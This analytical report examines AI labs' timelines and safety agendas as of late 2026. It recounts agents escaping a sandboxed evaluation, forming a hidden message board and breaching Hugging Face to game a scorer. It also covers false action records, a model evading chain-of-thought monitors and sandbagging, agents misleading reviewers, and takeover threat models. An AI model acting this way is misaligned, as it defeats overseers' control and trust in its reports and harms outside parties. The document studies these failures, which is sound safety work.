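They also managed the project badly. Both gave up their most ambitious targets within ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach afterwards. Both finished hours early with more than half of the budget for model use unspent, even though their own AI reviewers had never recommended acceptance and had raised many of the problems the human experts later found. They also ignored instructions about page limits, so neither paper met the conference's technical requirements.

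To check whether the software around the model caused the failures, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own coding tool, and nearly all the same failures appeared. The reviewers knew they were reading AI-written work and may have preferred their own approach to the question, but the scores were so low that bias is unlikely to explain the whole result. Two papers are also too few to estimate a success rate.

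The result is also quickly becoming outdated. Claude Fable 5.2 is about 16 points ahead of Opus 4.8 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, roughly a year of progress at the recent pace, so a November model may not fail in the same way. The failures in the study came from poor judgement rather than weak programming, and an agent that always met its page limit would still have produced a bad paper. This is relevant to the March 2028 goal because OpenAI's evidence of progress is mostly about programming and running experiments.

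This is compatible with the speed-up at Anthropic, where people still supply the judgement that the agents in the Kirgis study lacked.

### Google DeepMind's 2030 and the human ceiling

Google DeepMind called powerful AI by 2030 "plausible". No result in 2026 could refute that, but the year's mathematics results and METR's time horizons made it easier to defend. Preparing for powerful AI by 2030 now looks ordinary, and a lab that had planned only for slow progress would have been badly surprised by those results.

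The lab's leaders have given more definite personal forecasts. Shane Legg, a co-founder, told Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that he saw a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. He defined AGI as a machine that can do the kinds of thinking people typically can. That is a much lower standard than Exceptional AGI, the system in the lab's safety agenda, so his date doesn't apply to that system. CNBC reported in March 2025 that Demis Hassabis, the chief executive, expected human-level AI in five to ten years.

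More of the evidence from 2026 bears on the premise that AI capabilities will not stop at human level. When Shah and colleagues wrote the agenda, their best examples were narrow systems such as chess engines. Critics could reasonably reply that a general model trained on human writing might stall at about the level of the best writers in its data.

General models have now passed experts in several areas. Kirgis and colleagues cite evaluations in which agents beat experts at making small language models train faster and at using weaker models to train stronger ones. In mathematics, models have settled problems that no person had solved. All of these tasks have checkable answers, so reinforcement learning can reward a model for doing better than any example it has seen. There is little reason for improvement from this kind of training to stop at human level.

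Persuasion is a more interesting case because no program can mark an argument right or wrong. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and raised nearly three times as much in real donations as professional canvassers. People's responses still provide a measurable score, so a lab could train on them. But the result shows that models can exceed experts outside mathematics and programming. Their persuasiveness also makes it harder for people to judge their arguments on the merits.

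The premise that AI capabilities won't stop at the human level therefore has good support wherever success is measurable. It remains untested for work like designing a research programme, where models haven't yet reached that level. Google DeepMind's reason for the premise was that people alone couldn't supervise systems better than themselves, so the evidence is already strong enough to justify the work on amplified oversight.

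### Outside forecasts and what they are forecasting

Forecasters outside the labs give dates that look impossible to reconcile. Much of the spread comes from what each one is asked to predict.

| Forecaster | What must exist | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Greenblatt, late 2025 | AI at least as capable as Anthropic's powerful AI | More likely than not by about 2035 |
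| Forecasting Research Institute superforecasters, spring 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |

The two Metaculus questions show most clearly how much the date depends on the definition. Each had between 1,800 and 2,000 forecasters on the same website in the same month, yet the forecast dates are more than four years apart. The question with the later date requires a robot that can assemble a complicated model car, so a system could do every office job in the world and still not meet the criteria.

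The Forecasting Research Institute's definition is demanding in another way. A 90th-percentile professional is far below a Nobel laureate, but AI has to beat that professional in every occupation on the list, so the date depends on the last occupation in which it does. If there were 500 occupations, and AI independently had a 99.5% chance of having reached the standard in each, it would have only an 8% chance of having reached it in all of them. Real occupations share skills, so the effect would be smaller, but requiring every occupation rather than most can still delay the date by many years.

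The 2050 figure is also conditional on most of the panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Quoting 2050 without that condition overstates the experts' confidence. An 80% chance of the condition being met, multiplied by a 50% chance of it happening by 2050 if it is, gives about a 40% chance by 2050, so their unconditional median would be later.

Definitions don't explain all the differences between the stated dates. An expert who thinks AI will improve slowly will give a late date under any definition, and the evidence from 2026 has gone against that view. The Forecasting Research Institute itself says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

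Helpfully, Greenblatt said in advance how he would change his forecast. If the Anthropic schedule had held through June 2026, he would have put a 50% chance on powerful AI by the start of 2031. Actual progress fell between that schedule and his own expectations, so his rule suggests a median between 2031 and 2035. That is later than any date Anthropic has given, but still within the planning range of all three labs.

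Christiano's November lectures show how far some careful people's views have moved. He expects capabilities to improve much faster within a year or two, as AI starts to automate AI research the way it has begun to automate mathematics. He thinks this could soon lead to billions of agents that are better than the best people at almost everything. This is close to Amodei's "country of geniuses", only slightly later than Anthropic's timetable. But his forecast depends on AI automating research, and the Kirgis study found that agents failed at the part of research that doesn't resemble a mathematics problem. Repeating the study with late-2026 models and more than two papers would be a better guide to the date than another survey.

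## Whether gradual progress left time to correct mistakes

Whenever powerful AI arrives, the labs mean to fix the flaws in each generation of models before the next. They infer from continuity that they will have the chance, but capabilities can rise along a perfectly smooth curve while a lab overlooks a flaw, or notices it and fixes it too late. The inference needs four further premises:

- Weaker models show the same problems as stronger ones.
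- Tests detect those problems.
- The interval between generations is long enough to act.
- Safety research speeds up along with capabilities.

In its 2025 post on safety, OpenAI conceded that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones, but still concluded that deployment "aids rather than opposes safety" if progress is continuous. Miles Brundage objected that this reasoning inclines the company to release a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ex-policy lead Brundage accuses the company* (2025). His objection is strongest if one of the four premises is false, because the lessons gained from releasing models would then come too late.

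### Whether weaker models give warning

Reward hacking is the labs' best example of gradual progress leaving time to correct mistakes. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a game-playing agent from about ten years earlier that learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing a boat race. Language models later took similar shortcuts, such as finding answers on public websites. Developers had therefore studied the problem for years before any agent broke into another company's systems to raise its score.

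Chen, Wen and Kirchner provide more systematic evidence in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026). They studied ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery, in small open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each one, the training method they selected on the small model also worked on a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. That increase is modest compared with the gap to the labs' best models, but the agendas depend on this kind of transfer.

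The same researchers warn that a problem may be too minor in a weak model for anyone to test for it, yet become dangerous in a stronger one. Researchers could learn from the boat race that models exploit badly designed rewards, but could hardly have learned from it that a thousand agents would cooperate to do so.

### Whether tests still detect the problems

Models have already exceeded the range that some tests can measure. A developer relying only on METR's task suite would have gone half a year without knowing how long a task its newest model could complete, until results from longer tasks came out in November.

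Tests for bad behaviour can also fail because a model may hide what it is doing. OpenAI's main answer has been chain-of-thought monitoring, in which an AI system reads a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating or deception. Pachocki (2026) explains in *An Alien Mind* that if training rewards only the outcome, the model has no direct incentive to keep its plans out of its reasoning. Shah and colleagues likewise warn that training a model against its monitor may teach it to conceal bad behaviour.

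In early 2026, monitoring models' written reasoning looked like a sound method. METR tested the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and concluded that none could carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down (*Progress Report*, 2026). One METR researcher also spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. Monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately, so the protection depended heavily on models having to think in writing.

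On 3 September, OpenAI announced that this protection had weakened. Its *Safety overview* (2026) stated that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol because it had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to write down anything incriminating. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reported that the model card called the decrease "substantial". When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model sometimes got away with sabotage tasks, and it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without detection, which would keep the lab from learning much about its abilities.

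These results come mainly from tests in which OpenAI told the model to hide. The company found no evidence that Astra concealed reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and it judged Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. A model that writes down less incriminating reasoning might get fewer flags even if it behaved no better, but OpenAI's monitors also look at actions, so poorer detection probably doesn't explain the whole drop. However, Astra attacked unrequested targets far more often than Sol in the UK AI Security Institute's simulations, which is evidence against OpenAI's judgement.

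Three days after the release, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring was "progressively diminishing". Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AI systems, and labs do have to supervise those messages. Models have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and better pretraining has made them much smarter even without written reasoning. Ordinary progress makes these problems worse, even when it is smooth. Pachocki hopes to compensate with monitors, still in development at OpenAI, that also read the network's internal activity.

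Outside experts also worried about Astra's design. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) covered its use of looped transformers, which run the same layers of a network several times so that a model can do more work before it writes anything. Several experts were less concerned about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard.

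### Whether the interval is long enough

In 2023 Jan Leike, of OpenAI's Superalignment team, gave a reason to expect enough time to correct mistakes. He told Filan in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* that large pretraining runs usually take a few months, so even if AI began to improve AI, researchers could use the existing model during those months.

Labs have had roughly a few months between advances to correct mistakes. In the fifteen months after GPT-5 came out, at least six models set a new record on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or one about every eleven weeks. A single lab can move faster than that. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.8 12 days before Fable 5, so it had almost no time to learn from customers' use of the first model before launching the second.

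Release dates can also mislead because a lab's own staff use its strongest models first, as Anthropic's did with the three unreleased models in METR's assessment. Shah and colleagues rely partly on a model's many users, who will probably discover abilities that the lab overlooked. Unreleased models don't get that scrutiny, and one of them was behind the incident that most severely tested OpenAI's reasoning.

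### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The evaluation measured skill at exploiting software flaws, and OpenAI ran it with fewer safeguards than its released products have. Each agent was supposed to work alone on an isolated computer, but the agents got onto the internet, set up an unauthorised message board and attacked outside systems to try to pass the evaluation. Most of the activity came from what OpenAI calls Internal Model 1, a research model it never meant to release.

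METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents were involved. Cotra, who was also an investigator, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that around 700 of them took part in the attack. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information that would help them fool the scorer. Cotra had assumed that they were trying to steal answers, but they had worked out a general way to produce the answers within four hours. Their reasoning showed that they expected the scorer to check how they got the answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.

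| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves the first message for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 4–5 July | Agents' activity causes an outage, and OpenAI opens a security incident |
| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the affected system, but agents regain internet access and start a new message board |
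| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | A security alert prompts OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its own agents to the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

Sixty days passed between the first message and the break-in, so OpenAI had time to act. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed several warnings. The leaders who dealt with the July outage didn't know that the message board existed, although another team had seen signs of it in May. They treated the outage as a security fault, so they fixed a known vulnerability and removed exposed credentials. These fixes didn't address the behaviour that caused the outage, and the agents were communicating again the day the rebuilt system was ready.

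The general danger was public knowledge by then. METR had published its Frontier Risk Report on 19 May, a week after the first message. The report concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. They couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation, but METR expected more robust ones to become much more plausible within months. It also found that agents facing hard tasks routinely went beyond the limits set for them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* notes that Anthropic had reported similar escapes and that METR had documented dozens of other incidents across the major companies.

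OpenAI took eight days after the break-in began to notice anything unusual, and another day to learn that it was responsible. Hugging Face had noticed first. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials its agents had used and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

OpenAI had better defences than this record suggests, but didn't use them in these evaluations. It was already monitoring chains of thought in many of its training runs, and it estimates that its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI has since improved its monitors using what it learned from the investigation. OpenAI also knew how to restrain the models its customers used, but it ran these evaluations on a similar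 model without those restraints. In a later test, adding ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could cut a model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

OpenAI has since isolated its test systems more strictly, and it now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever models at Sol's level or above use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. After the most severe alerts, staff are to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. New training rewards agents for stopping safely when a task is impossible. This addresses a clear cause of the incident, because the evaluation's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. But several of the fixes depend on reading the chain of thought, and OpenAI published them eight days before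 it said that Astra's chain of thought was harder to monitor.

Outsiders can't check why the warnings of May and June led to so little, which is the part of the story that bears most on the agendas. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only 7 to 13 July for their 91-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

There is no sign that the incident required a jump in capability. Internal Model 1 was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and agents running Sol reproduced part of the attack. Progress seems to have been gradual, but the correction still came too late.

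### Having AI do the safety research

OpenAI's Superalignment plan was to speed up safety research by handing most of it to AI. Leike divided the work into ordinary engineering, such as running experiments, and harder questions about which experiments were worth running. He expected the whole field to automate the engineering and saw his team's job as automating the rest. Each system would then work out how to align its own successor.

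Leike also argued that if AI helped both fields equally, safety would gain more because fewer people work on it. This holds if AI adds the same amount of labour to each field, but if it makes every researcher ten times as productive, safety research stays as far behind as before. The outcome also depends partly on how a lab divides its computing power between the two fields.

Chen and colleagues tested part of this plan during a fellowship programme at Anthropic. For each of the ten bad behaviours, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They repeated a simple loop:

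1. Read a survey of earlier research and the results so far, then propose a training method in a short paper.
2. Submit the code to a monitor, which rejects methods that use test data or copy a stronger model.
3. Train the small target model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
4. Send the model to a separate evaluator, and share the score with the other agents.

The score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves, (new score − old score)/(1 − old score). A method that raises a model from 60% to 90% on a safety benchmark achieves three quarters of the possible improvement. The evaluator takes the geometric mean of these shares across three to five benchmarks, so a method that fails to improve one of them scores zero overall.

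Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents' best methods for ten behaviours closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. All ten methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas, covering seven of the behaviours, from 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety, who each had up to eight hours. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to surpass that idea. Starting the agents from a human idea made no difference.

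Chen and colleagues say that this is not a direct comparison. The people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, which biases it upwards. On three of the seven behaviours, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero, which may reflect the lack of a second try more than the quality of the ideas. In Anthropic's figures for deception, the automated method closed 85% of the gap and the average human idea closed 20%, but the best human idea was much closer to Claude's best.

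The check on general abilities was fairly coarse. Instruction-following scores fell after training in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five, but the models still passed because the drops were within the margin of error. Monitors caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent reran the same method hoping to score higher by chance, but in a few it tried to mislead the reviewer.

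Another experiment came closer to Leike's idea of each model aligning the next. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet had most of its safety training. Training on this data closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But Opus 4.8 was only two points stronger than Sonnet 5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is less than two months of progress at the industry's recent pace. Sonnet 5 was also optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the 65% result.

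Chen and colleagues limit their conclusion to problems that benchmarks or automated audits can measure. They didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. This is a serious gap, because unauthorised communication and probing of infrastructure became more common during a training run of that kind at OpenAI. Chen and colleagues also expect that harder failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. Each experiment would then take much longer, and safety could improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

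Research without a clear score is a harder test of the plan. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that AI agents doing alignment research would make the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch, because training removes the ones reviewers do catch. Agents built from the same model may also make the same errors, so agreement among them would be weak evidence that they are right. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* reports that case studies at the research group Arcadia Impact produced a couple of hundred batches of jargon-filled output per run, and that researchers who read through them often came away with wrong impressions.

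Anthropic concluded from one of its earlier experiments that the bottleneck in alignment research was moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations. That complicates the plan, because models had failed to design useful evaluations in METR's November tests. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* partly answers this concern by arguing that automated researchers could do a lot of work testing and improving the methods people use to evaluate AI. For now, the August study shows that AI can speed up the part of safety research that most resembles capabilities research. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast, but this report has no comparable estimate for safety research.

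### Iteration working, or the interval closing

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot", and it can be read as evidence that iteration works. The agents obtained only limited private data from Hugging Face and none from OpenAI's customers. OpenAI then traced the causes and changed its training and monitoring. Astra's better alignment scores support this view less than they seem to, because Pachocki attributes them to advances OpenAI had long been working on.

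Cotra thinks the time left to correct mistakes is running out. Six months earlier, the typical reward hack was a single agent editing a test or opening an answer file. Compared with that, she wrote, this incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", starting with control of the AI company itself. She expects that within about six months, agents will be able to keep a hidden group of copies running inside a lab. Her percentage is an impression, since nobody has a scale for measuring progress toward takeover, and agents able to start a hidden deployment would still be a long way from taking over.

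Cotra also doubts that the next warning will be as clear as this one, and that worry is harder to dismiss. About 7% of the transcripts she and her colleagues studied contained false records of what an agent had done. The agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer, but false records could also mislead a person reading the logs. Investigators could reconstruct the attack largely because the agents weren't trying to hide it from people. Learning from incidents works only while the first serious failure of each kind is visible and survivable.

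The dates partly support each side. The behaviour developed over weeks, and a company that passed warnings to the right people could probably have stopped it, so there was still time to correct mistakes as of July 2026. But the attack took only days, and the agents undid OpenAI's repair in less than a day. Only automated monitoring can respond that quickly, and OpenAI says its main form of monitoring is becoming less reliable, so the trend favours Cotra.

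Pachocki seems to accept much of this. He wrote that progress in alignment might not outpace progress in intelligence by enough, and that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. A lab that can't speed up its safety research can still give that research more time by delaying its next model. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* had already said that the whole field might need to slow down to study systems close to improving themselves.

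## Whether the agendas were revised

If assumptions about dates and pace guide the labs' plans, the labs should revise those plans when measurements contradict the assumptions. OpenAI first raised the idea of slowing down in general terms, then began to pause some of its own training in August 2026. By then, all three labs had rewritten their safety frameworks at least once. The table gives the most likely cause of each major change, judging from the lab's stated reason and the events just before it.

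| Date | Lab | Change | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI | Ends the Superalignment team | Staff departures |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Tests less often, adds a threshold for AI research | Experience of running the tests |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Revises the Preparedness Framework | Competition and faster releases |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Widens the Frontier Safety Framework | Not known |
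| October 2025 | OpenAI | Sets dated goals for automated research | Partly measured progress |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Drops its pledge to pause | Competition |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | Narrows its acceleration threshold | Problems with the definition |
| August–September 2026 | OpenAI | Pauses training, shelves a release | Incidents and failed safety tests |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | Calls for an industry slowdown | Progress, incidents and a resignation |
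| November 2026 | Anthropic | Declares the acceleration threshold met | Measured and expected progress |

Measured progress clearly drove only the last of these, though it contributed to several others.

### OpenAI

OpenAI ended the Superalignment team ten months after announcing it and more than three years before its deadline. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team, had resigned that week. Leike wrote publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI never gave the team the promised 20% of its computing power. OpenAI said it would spread the work across its other research groups.

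The pace of AI progress does not explain this decision, because a lab that thought superintelligence could arrive within the decade had as much reason to fund the team in 2024 as in 2023.

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities it tests for and the safeguards it requires at each level of capability. It added a clause, plainly a response to competition, that allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to keep its own protections stronger than the other developer's. Partly in response to faster progress, it also turned to automated tests that could keep up with more frequent releases.

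In the revision, OpenAI also removed persuasion from the capabilities it tracks as possible sources of severe harm and left it to rules on how people may use the models. That choice looks worse after the June 2026 preprint in which AI was more persuasive than debate champions.

OpenAI kept a category for AI that improves itself, but its top level is hard to reach. One way to qualify is to produce a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. If OpenAI doubled its pace, as METR thinks Anthropic has, it would still be far below that level. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling, so the same rate of progress could meet it without meeting OpenAI's.

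OpenAI's research goals of October 2025 partly replaced its 2023 Superalignment plan. When Jakub Pachocki announced them, he said that models could already handle tasks of about five hours and that superintelligence might be less than a decade away, so measured progress was part of the reason for the change. The 2023 plan was to build an automated alignment researcher, while the new goal is to build a system by March 2028 that does AI research in general, including alignment.

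The changes of August and September 2026 followed the Hugging Face incident, and Axios reported in August that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules because of the incident. On 7 August, according to Reuters, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber ability, the highest in its framework, and paused any internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter controls. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards.

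OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that it also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release, and held back its largest planned training run of that kind until 28 August. It declared Astra its first Critical model on 1 September and began releasing it two days later, limiting the most powerful cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Reaching the framework's highest level therefore seems to have delayed OpenAI by weeks.

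In late September, OpenAI announced a broader pause, saying it would stop "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. News reports tied the pause to different incidents. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent got around internet restrictions during a training run on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead cited agents that had probed US government sites over the summer. A few days later Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

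During the same two months, OpenAI called for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It also asked for mandatory national safety rules.

These measures depart from OpenAI's earlier agenda on when safeguards apply. In its 2025 post, OpenAI treated a model's release as the main occasion for learning about safety and applying safeguards. The 2026 measures also apply during training and testing, before any customer has used the model, because OpenAI's agents had caused harm at that stage. OpenAI has not said that its continuity premise was wrong, and it had no particular reason to after the incident, since the failure did not require a jump in capability.

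### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Until 2026, the policy committed the company not to train or deploy models unless it had adequate safeguards. Anthropic describes that commitment as independent of what other developers did. From October 2024, however, a footnote said the company might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent ones.

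Anthropic ended its promise to pause with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a complete rewrite that took effect on 24 February. Transformer headlined its article on the rewrite "The end of voluntary pauses". *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the July edition, keeps the reasoning. Anthropic argues that what matters to society is the total risk from all developers. If a careful company stopped while others continued, it says, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models.

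This argument is about competition, and it is a forecast, because Anthropic concedes that the situation "has not yet arisen". It doesn't depend on whether AI progresses faster or slower than expected, although faster progress makes a pause more damaging to a company whose rivals don't pause.

Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. It will still delay development in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses its threshold for automated AI research:

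- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
- **Every competitor is careful.** If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

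Neither commitment applies when a careless rival is close behind, which is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. That seems to be roughly the situation in late 2026, since OpenAI's models are close to Anthropic's and Pachocki wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Anthropic does say it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, and it revised the policy in April 2026 to make this clearer.

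Anthropic has replaced the old promise with more public disclosure. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals, and it publicly grades its own progress toward those goals. If it justifies going ahead partly by arguing that its rivals are just as dangerous, it must say so and get approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to protect the company's mission.

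Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, included the loss of the pledge in a list of complaints, which Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Dario Amodei replied by listing sacrifices the company had made for safety, including delaying the release of Mythos and aggressively filtering requests about biology. These are evidence of good faith, but the old pledge was valuable because it required less trust in the company.

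### The dramatic-acceleration threshold

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is the part of its policy most closely connected to measured progress. A model could cross it by being able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Alternatively, Anthropic could observe or expect "dramatic acceleration", which has several conditions:

- AI capabilities are improving at twice the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI.
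- That rate is also twice the fastest that Anthropic sustained, over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed much.
- It is plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more chips.
- If the trend continued, it would probably lead to still greater acceleration.

Twice the rate means making two years of progress in one. If computation and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, together they grow ninefold. At twice the rate, they would grow 81-fold in a year, because the second ninefold increase multiplies the first.

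In July 2026, Anthropic revised the last condition to emphasize acceleration. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI, but AI tools restored the old pace. AI would then have doubled the pace compared with a world without it, but Anthropic's models would be improving no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this would not count, because whatever was slowing progress might continue to cancel out AI's help. That makes sense for a threshold meant to catch runaway self-improvement, but it also means Anthropic could come to depend on AI for half its progress without reaching the threshold.

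Anthropic has revised this definition repeatedly, and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". The company has had the same difficulty in its risk reports. In the February 2026 report, it argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research in any field, but in a review published in May, METR found the evidence inadequate. METR faulted the staff survey and objected that Anthropic had neglected the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before fully automating it. METR accepted the conclusion only because other evidence had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. It recommended that Anthropic report measures that would reveal acceleration earlier.

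Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* covered models in use on 15 July, a week after the new definition took effect. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic judged from early signs that the speed-up was "less than a factor of 2". The company thought AI had probably not caused the faster progress of 2025 but had since done much to sustain it.

METR, which also saw the private version of the report, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) that these models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. METR added that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then. ETV Bharat reported that METR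 also thought the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

A factor of 1.97 is less than 2, but the difference is far too small to measure. The statement was accurate but misleading, because a reader of the public report would probably have pictured something well short of a doubling. The July revision came suspiciously soon beforehand, but it probably made no difference to this result, because it excludes cases where progress is steady or slowing, and Anthropic's was speeding up.

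Anthropic's published speed-up estimates rose through the autumn. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the estimate was at least 1.5 in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 in late September, and about 1.7 for Haiku 5.5.

### From "may imminently meet" to "met"

Anthropic made its position clearer in papers it filed with the US stock market regulator before selling shares to the public. It rewrote the same paragraph twice in about two weeks:

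| Filing date | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October 2026 | It might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November 2026 | It had already failed to identify one in time, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 10 November 2026 | It had "made a determination that we have met this threshold" |

Anthropic said it based the determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. On 9 November, in the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, it had said that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, but that this assessment was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one is about a single model and the later one is about where the company's research is heading. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența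 artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, which relays a Gizmodo article, describes the same change between the November filings.

Anthropic had good reason to act on expectations, because the research behind faster progress is months old by the time a benchmark shows it, and a company that waits for proof will always declare the threshold late. But Anthropic hasn't published the forecasts it relied on. Zinner points out that the company has not said which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. METR lists forecasts for future models among the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

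It isn't even clear that Anthropic had met its own definition by October on METR's central figures. METR put progress at about twice the earlier pace, which satisfies the comparison with the past. But the policy also compares the current pace with the one Anthropic would expect today without AI. METR estimated that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up, which puts AI's own effect at about 1.7 times, short of a doubling. Cotra compared METR's result with the fastest earlier pace and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Either reading is reasonable with estimates this uncertain, and Anthropic deserves credit for choosing the one that gives it more duties.

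### What Anthropic has to do now

Under the July policy, crossing the threshold commits Anthropic to several pieces of work:

- ambitious research projects on security, with the aim of protecting its models from the world's best-resourced attackers
- an "eyes on everything" system that logs all critical AI development and uses AI to search the logs for threats, including suspicious behaviour by employees or by AI systems
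- systematic assessments of Claude's alignment, including attempts to fool its own auditing methods and study of the model's internal workings
- internal testing that finds ways around its safeguards better than all the participants in its public bug-bounty programmes combined
- risk reports on all of this, reviewed by at least one disinterested outside expert

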